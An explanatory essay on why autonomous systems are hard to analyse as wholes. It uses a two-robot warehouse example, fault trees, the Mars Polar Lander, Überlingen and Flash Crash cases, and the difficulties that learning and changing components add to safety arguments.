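# Why autonomous systems are hard to analyse as wholes

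## What does it mean to analyse an autonomous system as a whole?

An autonomous system is a machine or a piece of software that chooses its own actions for some time without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents built on language models all qualify to some degree. Few of them work alone. A driverless car shares the road with other cars, takes map data from a server and may rely on a remote operator at a difficult junction, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on all of these together. Engineers have good methods for showing that a brake or a sensor will work, but much weaker ones for showing that a collection of brakes, sensors, programs and people will behave safely once they interact. Analysing a system as a whole means making claims about the collection and supporting them with more than evidence that each part works.

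Autonomy comes in degrees, so aviation engineers speak of "increasingly autonomous" systems. The phrase comes from the US National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) and covers systems that perform more complex tasks, for longer, with less human intervention than their predecessors. The spectrum of autonomy runs from the ordinary autopilot to an aircraft that needs no pilot.

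The National Research Council committee listed eight technical barriers to autonomous aviation systems, including "system complexity and resilience". More autonomy creates new dependencies among aircraft, controllers and ground equipment, so a disturbance in one place could sharply degrade the performance of the whole system. The committee wrote that designers tend to concentrate on what each vehicle carries on board and neglect the coordination between vehicles. Complexity did not make the committee's shorter list of four especially hard barriers, but verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose) did, and it also involves analysing the system as a whole. In the twentieth century, examiners could assess an aircraft and its crew separately because the standards for the two were mostly independent. The committee argued that once pilot and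 machine share cognitive tasks, examiners have to assess them together.

### A warehouse with two robots

The basic terms are easier to define with a small invented example. Two mobile robots carry goods between a storeroom and a packing area. The single aisle between the two rooms is too narrow for the robots to pass each other. Each robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A program called the scheduler sends radio messages that give one robot at a time permission to enter the aisle. One human supervisor watches a screen and can halt everything.

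A robot with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which is 1 metre at 2 m/s and 2 m/s². Two such robots that meet head-on need 2 metres between them if both brake immediately. If each takes *t* seconds to react, each travels another 2*t* metres before braking, so they need a gap of 2 + 4*t* metres. A half-second delay doubles the gap to 4 metres.

A *system* is a set of parts, which may include people and organisations, studied together with the connections between them and within a stated *boundary*. The analyst chooses the boundary to suit the question. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US nuclear regulator, illustrates this with a desk telephone. If the bell is too quiet to hear from the far end of the house, the analyst can draw the boundary tightly around the telephone. If there is static on the line, the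 boundary has to include cables and switching equipment. In the warehouse, an analyst asking whether robot A can stop within a metre can draw the boundary around that robot. To find out whether the robots will collide, the analyst also has to include robot B, the scheduler, the radio and the supervisor, and arguably the manager who sets the supervisor's hourly targets.

An *interaction* is any way one part's behaviour changes another's, through messages, shared resources or the physical surroundings. If robot A drops a box in the aisle, it changes what robot B will do without sending it a message. People tend to overlook interactions that don't involve messages.

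An *emergent property* is a property of the whole that nobody can determine by examining any part alone. Examples are safety and the number of boxes that get through the aisle in an hour. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, distinguishes the systems approach from holism, the doctrine that one must take wholes at face value and not analyse them. A systems analyst accepts that the whole has properties the parts lack, and tries to explain those properties by how the parts are arranged.

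A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss when conditions around the system are bad enough. For example, it is a hazard for both robots to be heading towards each other in the aisle. They may both stop in time on a dry floor with plenty of room, but they may collide if the floor is wet.

Finally, suppose another company owns robot B, leases it out and updates the robot's software on its own timetable. The warehouse is now closer to a *system of systems*, a system whose parts are themselves complete systems, separately owned or run. Ryan notes that the term has no standard definition, but engineers usually look for most of the traits Maier listed: the parts operate independently, are managed independently and sit in different places, while the whole shows emergent behaviour and keeps evolving.

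### Safe and reliable are different things

Leveson (2011) argues at length early in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system built from dependable parts can still be unsafe. *Reliability* is the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. *Safety* is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench (give or take effects such as heat), but can judge its safety only in the context of a particular plant. Similarly, a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it in the mall is much less safe.

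Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while constantly leaking poison. In the warehouse, a robot that halts at any radio interference is unreliable but mostly safe, as long as it doesn't block the fire exit. Accidents can also happen without a broken part, as when both robots fully meet their specifications but still end up nose to nose.

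Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". This is logically correct, but reliability can still matter to safety. The 1-metre stopping distance assumes that the brakes work, so any sensible safety argument about the warehouse must include their reliability, though it can't rest on reliability alone.

### Analysis by parts

Most safety engineering nevertheless proceeds by decomposition: take the system apart, study the pieces, and combine the results. Two methods dominate.

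In a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst works from the bottom up. She lists the parts, writes down the ways each can fail, and traces what each failure would do to the system. Three lines of an FMEA for the warehouse might read as follows.

| Part | Way of failing | Effect on the warehouse | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver, robot A | Receives nothing | Robot A waits at the mouth of the aisle | Delay |
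| Brakes, robot A | Half the normal force | Stopping distance grows from 1 to 2 metres | Possible collision |
| Scheduler | Clears both robots at once | Both robots enter the aisle | Possible collision |

In a *fault tree*, the analyst works from the top down. She starts with one unwanted event and asks what would have to happen for it to occur, joining the causes with AND and OR until she reaches failures for which she has data. For example, the event "the robots collide in the aisle" requires that both robots are in the aisle AND that at least one of them does not stop. Both can be in the aisle because the scheduler cleared both OR because one entered without clearance. If each of these happens once in 10,000 crossings, the chance that both robots are in the aisle is about 2 in 10,000, because for rare events an OR is close to a sum. A robot does not stop if its obstacle sensor fails OR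 its brakes fail. If each of these has a 1 in 1,000 chance per crossing on each robot, the chance that at least one robot does not stop is about 4 in 1,000. An AND between independent events is a product, so the result is about 8 collisions in 10 million crossings.

That number is useful, and the methods have proved their value, though NASA has not always relied on them. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo programme put the odds of getting astronauts to the moon and back so low that it discouraged the agency from making such calculations. NASA relied on FMEA and other non-numerical methods until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, then returned to fault trees. The handbook credits probabilistic analysis with finding weaknesses that had escaped some of the best engineers,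 including accidents that grow out of several common and nearly harmless events. Decomposition can therefore reveal some dangerous combinations of events.

Leveson identifies three assumptions that decomposition rests on. The first is that the parts can be separated, so that studying them one by one does not distort the result. The second is that they behave the same alone as together, which excludes feedback loops. The third is that the rules for assembling them are simple enough for the analyst to treat their interactions separately from their inner workings. All three hold in Newton's astronomy. Ryan recounts that Newton had to consider only about ten of some 100,000 objects in the solar system. The pull between any two of them does not depend on the others, so he could take the pairs one at a time and add up the forces.

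The warehouse calculation depends on the same assumptions. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the scheduler's mistakes are independent of the robots' sensor failures. Suppose instead that every double clearance comes from a dip in the power supply, and that the same dip dims the lights the robots need to see. Then each double clearance causes a collision, and the risk per crossing is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 125 times the calculated figure. Fault tree analysts know this problem well, and Stamatelatos and colleagues discuss such common causes at length. Feedback is harder for them to handle. A fault tree runs one way, from causes up to the event at the top, and cannot contain a loop, so the handbook explains how to cut loops to make them fit. That may do no harm in many machines, but when two robots each slow down because the other has slowed down, an analyst would want to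 study the loop itself.

### When the parts come apart cleanly

The economist Herbert Simon gave a good account of when decomposition is safe. He observed that complex systems often come in layers, and that interactions tend to be strong and frequent inside a subsystem but weak and slow between subsystems. He called such a system *nearly decomposable*. In Ryan's summary, the pieces inside one subsystem then affect those inside another only in aggregate, so an analyst can ignore the individual interactions between them.

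A robot's motor controller might correct the wheels a hundred times a second, while the scheduler sends a message once a minute. On the scheduler's timescale, all those corrections can be summarised by the fact that the robot stops within a metre. That summary is no longer enough if the robots follow each other closely and adjust their speeds to each other many times a second, because the coupling between them is then about as fast as the coupling inside them.

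Designers can also build near-decomposability into a system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute the safety of air traffic control to this. Its designers divided the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. These wide gaps reduce the number of aircraft the system can handle. Dulac and colleagues point out that engineers build tightly coupled systems because these often do more, and more efficiently. The warehouse owner who wants more boxes per hour will have the same incentive to choose tight coupling.

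Some scientists hoped early on for a general science that would cover systems where near-decomposability fails. In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver described a gap between simple machines, which mechanics handles, and huge disorderly crowds, which statistics handles. He called the problems in this gap "organized complexity". The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy tried to fill the gap with general systems theory, a search for mathematical structures that different sciences share. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby came closer to a formula with his *law of requisite variety*. Let *V*<sub>D</sub> be the variety of the disturbances that strike a system, *V*<sub>R</sub> the variety of responses open to its regulator, and *V*<sub>O</sub> the variety of outcomes, each measured as the logarithm of a number of possibilities. Then *V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>. If eight kinds of trouble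 can strike the warehouse, each needing its own remedy, and the supervisor has only "stop" and "go", at least four different outcomes remain possible whatever she does. The law is a theorem, and it is a good reason to distrust a lone supervisor with so few responses. But to use it, someone must first list the disturbances and count those that the same response would cure as one, and Ryan remarks that the law depends heavily on this way of counting. Nobody has such a list for a busy warehouse, let alone a city street. General systems theory was no more useful for calculation. Ryan concludes that it yielded several theories of hierarchy instead of one theory of systems, and that its founders asked questions they lacked the methods to answer. Engineers took a vocabulary of feedback, emergence and open systems from both, but very few numerical results.

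### Six tests for a theory of the whole

A theory would have to meet several demands at once to improve on this vocabulary and work where decomposition fails. Six questions cover most of these demands.

1. Does it derive properties of the whole from the parts and their connections? Watching the warehouse for a year and counting collisions gives a fact about that warehouse. A theory should allow an engineer to predict the count from the robots, the aisle and the scheduler, and to predict how it changes if the aisle gets longer.

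2. Does it give bounds or probabilities? The formula 2 + 4*t* is a bound, and 8 in 10 million is a probability. A diagram with arrows between the robots may be enlightening, but an owner can't decide from it whether to open the doors.

3. Does it survive learning and updates? Vesely and colleagues hold that a changed system is a new system and needs a new analysis; a four-engined aircraft with two engines out is already any one of six different aircraft. By that standard, robots that learn from each day's work would need a fresh analysis every morning.

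4. Does it allow parts that join, leave or belong to others? A third robot may arrive on Monday, and the firm that owns robot B may refuse to show anyone its code.

5. Does it include people and organisations? The supervisor is a part of the system, and she adapts. Leveson reports the experience of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found over many years in nuclear power that people compensated for local safety improvements in ways nobody had predicted.

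6. Does it scale, and do different analysts get the same answer? The two robots, the scheduler and the supervisor make six pairs. With two hundred robots there are 20,301. As for agreement, Leveson points out that when investigators trace an accident backwards, the place where they stop and declare a root cause is arbitrary: sometimes it is the first thing they feel able to fix, sometimes the one that embarrasses nobody important.

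## How can a system fail when every part works as specified?

Real accidents are seldom as clear-cut as the case of two working warehouse robots that end up nose to nose, because investigators usually also find something broken or neglected. The loss of a Mars lander in 1999, a mid-air collision in 2002 and a stock market crash in 2010 come fairly close. In each, most of the parts did what their makers had specified, and the harm came from how the parts interacted.

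### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had built the lander without the ability to transmit during its descent, so there were no flight data to study. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software had probably shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground.

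The lander's three legs swung out at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg produced a voltage when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and took two touchdown readings in a row to mean that the leg was down. At 40 metres it also checked for broken sensors. If a sensor showed touchdown on two consecutive readings while the lander was still in the air, the software ignored that sensor from then on.

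The jolt of the legs swinging out made the sensors give a brief false signal, which in tests lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot span two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. Between those lengths it depends on timing, and a 16-millisecond signal spans two readings about six times in ten. When a signal spanned two readings, the software set a flag to record that the leg had touched down. The flag stayed set after the signal ended because no code reset it. At 40 metres the sensor correctly showed no contact, so it passed the health check. The software was now allowed to act on the flag, and it cut the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, roughly nine times the intended speed.

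Engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck in the "on" position, which it handled, but not with a sensor that came on for an instant and then worked normally.

The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 metres (later changed to 40). This was partly a safeguard against false signals, though the requirements did not mention them explicitly. According to JPL's reconstruction, engineers left this rule out when they turned the system requirements into a software specification. Testers work from the specification, so they never tested for it. Another requirement was to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in processor workload had caused trouble on other missions. This sensible precaution meant that the software was already reading the sensors when the legs swung out.

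Several people came close to finding the problem:

- On 16 June 1997 a leg test showed the false signals. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there.
- In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running. An error in a drawing had led to miswired sensors, which gave no signal. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but didn't repeat the deployment.
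- Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree that included this very failure. The contractor's description of the software reassured them.

The error was discovered only when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the software still commanded an engine shutdown.

JPL had little doubt about this explanation, though without flight data it also listed six other plausible causes. If the explanation is right, the sensors behaved as their engineers knew they would, and the software met the specification its programmers had received but violated the system requirement one level above it.

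### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing paths over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a last-resort collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. When two aircraft with TCAS come dangerously close, the equipment issues coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

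The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the work of Germany's federal air accident bureau.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing pilot begins his descent |
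| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft and no sign of a TCAS malfunction. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required separation, but it might also have prevented the collision. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the impact, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Either method would probably have worked if both crews had relied on it, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed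 TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

TCAS was designed to take priority over air traffic control. But the Tupolev's operations manual described TCAS in a way that put air traffic control first, and the BFU judged the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. When the Tupolev's copilot said TCAS was telling them to climb, the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. TCAS had no link to the ground, so the controller did not know he was contradicting it.

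Much more had gone wrong on the ground. The controller was alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had switched off the visual warning of approaching conflicts, and he didn't know. It had also cut the direct telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger about two minutes before the collision could not get through. Every part of the aircraft and TCAS worked, but the same was not true of the Zurich control centre. The failures in Zurich explain how the aircraft came so close to each other, but not why a last-resort system in perfect working order then failed to separate them. The explanation for that lies in how TCAS, the controller and the rules for pilots combined.

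### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that the Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points in about ten minutes, a loss of about $800 billion in market value. Some shares sold for a penny and others for more than $100,000.

The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the start of the crash to a fund company that wanted to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is fairly cautious when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading programs, which hold contracts only briefly. They began selling the same contracts back and forth, so the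 volume soared although few lasting buyers had arrived, and the fund's program sold faster in response.

Other firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved too sharply to trust. The pauses protected those firms but removed offers to buy just when sellers needed them. For some shares, the only offers left were placeholders at prices such as a penny, which dealers had posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected to trade at. Orders to sell at any price then went through at a penny. The futures market began to recover after an exchange safeguard stopped trading for five seconds.

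*Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* attributes the crash to the interaction of these programs and rules out a software bug. It uses the term *coalition of systems* for a system of systems with nobody in charge. Rival firms owned the trading programs, kept their workings secret and could change them without asking anyone. Navinder Sarao, a British trader who was active that day, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. At least one participant was therefore breaking the rules, but most of the selling came from programs that were following their own rules.

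### Some properties are lost when parts are joined

Some properties of parts survive when an engineer connects them. For example, if two warehouse robots each stay at or below 2 metres per second, whether alone or with other robots, then neither exceeds that speed when they work together. But secrecy does not always survive, and there is a proof of this.

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Daryl McCullough studied machines that handle both secret and public messages. Roughly, such a machine is secure if someone who sees only its public messages can learn nothing about the secret ones that users send in. McCullough showed that connecting two secure machines can produce an insecure system.

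In a simplified version of his example, machine A receives secret messages from its users and exchanges a random number of secret messages with machine B. At some point A publicly signals "stop" and announces whether the total number of secret messages it has handled is odd or even. B, which has no users, stops counting at A's signal and publicly announces whether its own total is odd or even.

Let *u* be the number of messages from machine A's users and *m* the number that A exchanges with machine B. A announces whether *u* + *m* is odd or even, and B announces the same for *m*. Since *m* is random, neither announcement alone reveals anything about *u*. But an outsider who hears both can tell that *u* is even if they match and odd if they differ. Together the machines leak one bit of the users' secret, though each passes the security test alone.

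Secrecy depends on the whole set of a machine's possible runs, because every run must have an alternative, with different secret messages, that looks the same from outside. Connecting A to B rules out many of these alternatives, because both machines must now have the same *m*. McCullough later defined a stricter property, called restrictiveness, that still holds when machines are connected. So some guarantees can be built up from parts, but the designer may have to demand more of each part than it would need if it worked alone. Contracts between components use the same idea.

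### Features that get in each other's way

Telephone engineers ran into a version of this problem in the 1980s as they added services to ordinary phone lines. They called it the *feature interaction problem*. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation. Call forwarding on busy sends the second call to another number. Each feature works on its own, but if a customer has both, a second call triggers two incompatible responses.

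Interference can also happen without any visible conflict. Suppose Anna bars her phone from calling a number, then rings Ben, whose phone forwards his calls to that number. The exchange connects her to the barred number because the barring feature checked the number she dialled, which was Ben's, and the forwarding feature redirected the call as Ben wanted.

Überlingen resembles the call-waiting example, since a single danger set off two incompatible responses. Something similar could happen in the warehouse. The robots might have one rule to drive out of the aisle when the fire alarm sounds and another to stop where they are if they lose radio contact. Each rule is good on its own, but they conflict if a fire destroys the radio.

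Engineers can often settle a conflict like this with a priority rule. Three months after the collision, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller tells them. Writing the rule is easy once somebody has noticed the conflict, but conflicts can be hard to find because functions can combine in so many ways. A system with *n* functions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so 30 functions make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. At one minute per test, an engineer could test the pairs in about seven hours and the triples in just under three days. Testing all of the roughly 1.07 billion combinations of two or more functions would take about 2,000 years.

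Most of these combinations are harmless, and testing the pairs is a good start. But the controller's late instruction at Überlingen resulted from a larger combination: a missing visual warning, dead telephone lines, a resting colleague and a delayed Airbus he was guiding to a different airport at the same time. The count also leaves out timing, and on the Mars lander a difference of a few milliseconds mattered.

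*Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* distinguishes two kinds of complexity. In *epistemic complexity*, the relationships within a system may be fixed and understandable in principle, but there are too many for anyone to work through. In *inherent complexity*, the relationships themselves keep changing, as they do when trading firms revise their programs, so any analysis soon goes out of date. The article concludes that the behaviour of coalitions is "impossible to predict completely". That seems right, but a safeguard can help without complete prediction. The five-second pause in the futures market did so even though nobody had predicted the crash in detail.

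### Why multiplying failure probabilities misleads

The most basic problem with multiplying failure probabilities in a fault tree for Mars Polar Lander is that the lander could crash without any sensor failing. Perfectly reliable sensors would have lowered the calculated risk without making the landing any safer.

The spare sensors added to the danger because any one of the three could stop the engines, which gave three chances of a false signal. They did protect against a missed signal. If each sensor independently misses one touchdown in 100, all three miss it only once in a million landings. But in the two most realistic tests that JPL described, which used the next lander in a cold vacuum chamber, three of the six leg deployments would have caused a shutdown. Six is a very small sample, but if each leg has a one in two chance of triggering a shutdown and the legs are independent, the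 chance that at least one does so is 7 in 8.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, an essay on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations often get a false sense of control from calculating a system's risk from the failure probabilities of its parts. Analysts assign each component a low probability, sometimes relying on the manufacturer's word and assuming proper maintenance, then multiply the figures and dismiss the risk because the result is tiny. Evidence about how a part performs in one setting can also mislead in another. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing defended a subsystem of the 737 MAX to regulators by citing its good performance in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed.

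Multiplying failure probabilities can mislead even when parts do fail and share no power supply or other physical cause of failure. The best-known evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two given versions fail together on one input in a million.

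John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment they published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for an imaginary missile-defence system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on one million random inputs and compared the programs' answers with those of a reference program.

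Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 per cent. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs if their failures were independent. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with more than 99 per cent confidence. Programmers working separately had mishandled some of the same awkward special cases in the geometry.

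Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation a year earlier. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the rate at which both versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, as before. But two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent.

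The experiment drew strong criticism, chiefly from Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his colleagues. They objected that the development process had been too informal and the acceptance tests too light, leaving faults that a proper N-version process would have removed. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions are useless. The reply seems convincing on this point. A stricter process may well reduce the number of shared faults, and a vote among versions can still be more reliable than a single program. But an engineer who wants to multiply the remaining failure rates needs separate evidence that the failures are independent.

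### Is it just a missing requirement?

A sceptic could object that these accidents were just ordinary engineering mistakes. Thomas Young, who chaired a wider NASA review of the Mars failures, took roughly this view of the lander, blaming "inadequate software design and systems tests", according to Spaceflight Now. JPL itself wrote in one place that the software "was not properly implemented", and the next lander's programmers fixed the problem with one line of code that resets the flag. Similarly, the sceptic could say that the Tupolev crew lacked a clear instruction to obey TCAS, and that the fund's selling program lacked a minimum price. On this view, some part always had an incomplete specification and so wasn't really working.

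Tracing the failure to a missing requirement is useful because it directs attention to cheap, local repairs, and more careful handling of requirements might well have saved the lander. But any accident can be described this way, because some restriction on some part would always have prevented it. The missing requirement also depends on the other parts. Nobody could have worked out that the flag needed resetting by studying the software alone. They would also have had to know that the legs jolt when they open, that the jolt disturbs the sensors, and that it happens after the software has started reading them. Engineers could instead have filtered the signal or started the readings later, so which part looks faulty in hindsight depends partly on which repair one prefers. With learned components, there may be no line of code to correct.

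Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually well known and that organisations failed to act on them. The lander fits this fairly well, since engineers had measured the false signals more than two years before the landing. Überlingen does too, since two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided seventeen months earlier after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The Flash Crash fits less well. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* describes the conditions as probably unforeseeable for the firms involved, and even a diligent firm could not have inspected its rivals' programs to find out what its own was missing.

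## What does autonomy add to the difficulty?

The lander's software, TCAS and the trading programs of 2010 all followed rules that somebody had written down, so investigators could read the rules afterwards and see how they had gone wrong. Autonomous machines often act without such rules, in places their makers don't control and with nobody ready to step in. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that this takes away four things safety engineers have relied on: a person who can take over, deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context and a complete specification before use.

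### Four assumptions that no longer hold

A system's safety is easier to argue for when a person can take over. The analyst doesn't have to foresee everything that might go wrong with an autopilot if a pilot will notice and take the controls. The person also lowers the failure rate. If a driving program mishandles one junction in 10,000, and an attentive driver independently catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, only one junction in a million goes wrong. Without the driver, the program has to make mistakes a hundredth as often to achieve the same result.

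Sometimes a person is present but too slow. Rueß and Burton give the example of automatic emergency braking, which has to act faster than any human can. In the warehouse, two robots heading towards each other need a gap of 14 metres if the supervisor takes three seconds to notice and halt them, but only 4 metres if they react by themselves in half a second.

A deterministic machine always takes the same action given the same inputs, so if it passes a test once, it will pass again under the same conditions. A machine whose behaviour varies from run to run may pass a test once and fail it the next time. For example, a robot that fails to stop in one run out of 100 has a 99 per cent chance of passing any single test and about a 5 per cent chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of passing 300 in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester therefore needs about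 300 runs of the same situation without a failure, compared with one run for a deterministic machine.

This problem is older than AI. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of the software controlling a vehicle's acceleration, in which engineers found that several processes might read the sensors in an unpredictable order and judged the software "untestable". A trained neural network, by contrast, usually gives the same output for exactly the same input. But a camera almost never records exactly the same scene twice, and changing a single pixel can sometimes change a network's answer.

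An analyst can list what a machine will meet if its operating context is well defined, as it is for a lift in its shaft or a train on its rails. A car on a city street can meet almost anything, and Rueß and Burton point out that engineers choose AI mainly for situations whose details nobody can know in advance. Carmakers try to build such a list by collecting driving scenarios from fleets around the world, but it's unclear how anyone would know when they have enough. Describing a scene with 40 yes-or-no features gives about 1.1 trillion combinations, and these still leave out any feature that nobody thought of. In one fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, the danger came from the combination of a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

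A complete specification gives testers something to compare the machine with, but for a learned component, training data largely takes its place. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian, so engineers supply thousands of labelled pictures. The labels give the right answer for those pictures but not for other cases. If the component keeps learning in service, even this partial description goes out of date. Rueß and Burton conclude that the main software safety standards for aircraft and cars do not readily apply to such systems.

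### The gap between what engineers want and what they write

Even a detailed specification may fail to capture what its writers want. Rueß and Burton use a term from earlier work, *semantic gap*, for this difference between the intended and the specified function. They attribute it to the complexity and unpredictability of both the machine and its surroundings, and to machines taking over decisions that people used to make by intuition or ethical judgement.

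The UK Highway Code tells drivers who have just overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. A learner picks up what this means from an instructor, but a programmer has to turn it into something like a distance. If she chooses 20 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second will pull in only two-thirds of a second ahead of the one it has passed. In a slow queue, the same car may never find a gap long enough to return to its lane. A formula that uses speed would be better, though it would still need adjusting for rain, lorries and nervous drivers.

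In the case of Mars Polar Lander, somebody had written down the missing requirement, but engineers lost it between two documents. A semantic gap can be harder to find because the missing part may not be in any document, and tests against the specification won't reveal it. As a result, engineers can't be confident that a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, reflects how safe the system is.

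### Parts that change, predict one another and meet by chance

Makers of autonomous systems often keep changing them after approval. Suppose the firm that owns robot B updates it to brake at 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, so that fragile goods don't fall off. B now needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1. The firm may consider this perfectly safe, but the two robots now need a gap of 5 metres instead of 4 when they meet head-on, so robot A's settings are now wrong even though nobody changed them.

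Prediction causes a different problem. Robot A may learn that B usually gives way at the aisle, and so stop slowing down there. B may learn the same about A. Each prediction was right when the robot learned it, but becomes wrong once the other robot acts on its own prediction. This undermines the common practice of testing a machine against recorded traffic. A recording of B shows what B did when A still slowed down, but it can't react to A's new behaviour. Human drivers also have to predict one another, but they can often settle who goes first with a glance or a wave. Researchers now run experiments on related problems with groups of language-model agents.

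Machines can also form groups that nobody designed. Rueß and Burton describe a self-driving car in heavy traffic among human drivers and automated cars from other manufacturers, whose makers have not agreed on norms of behaviour. For a few minutes these vehicles form a system of systems, over which each manufacturer has little or no control. Suppose four driverless cars from different makers arrive together at a junction where drivers take turns. If each is programmed to let the others go first when in doubt, none of them will move. No single manufacturer has all the software needed to test for this.

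Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, expects machines to form such groups deliberately too, joining temporary federations to carry out complex tasks. An analyst who draws the system boundary around one car can miss the group, but if she draws it around the group, the membership can change before she finishes.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

If analysis is this difficult, one alternative is to let the cars drive and count the crashes. Let *r* be the probability of a death per mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> when *r* is small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the tester needs a deathless distance so long that a car with rate *r* would have had at most a 5 per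 cent chance of achieving it:

*e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3.0/*r*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3.0 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

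A single death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a test with no deaths would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the tester would need about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

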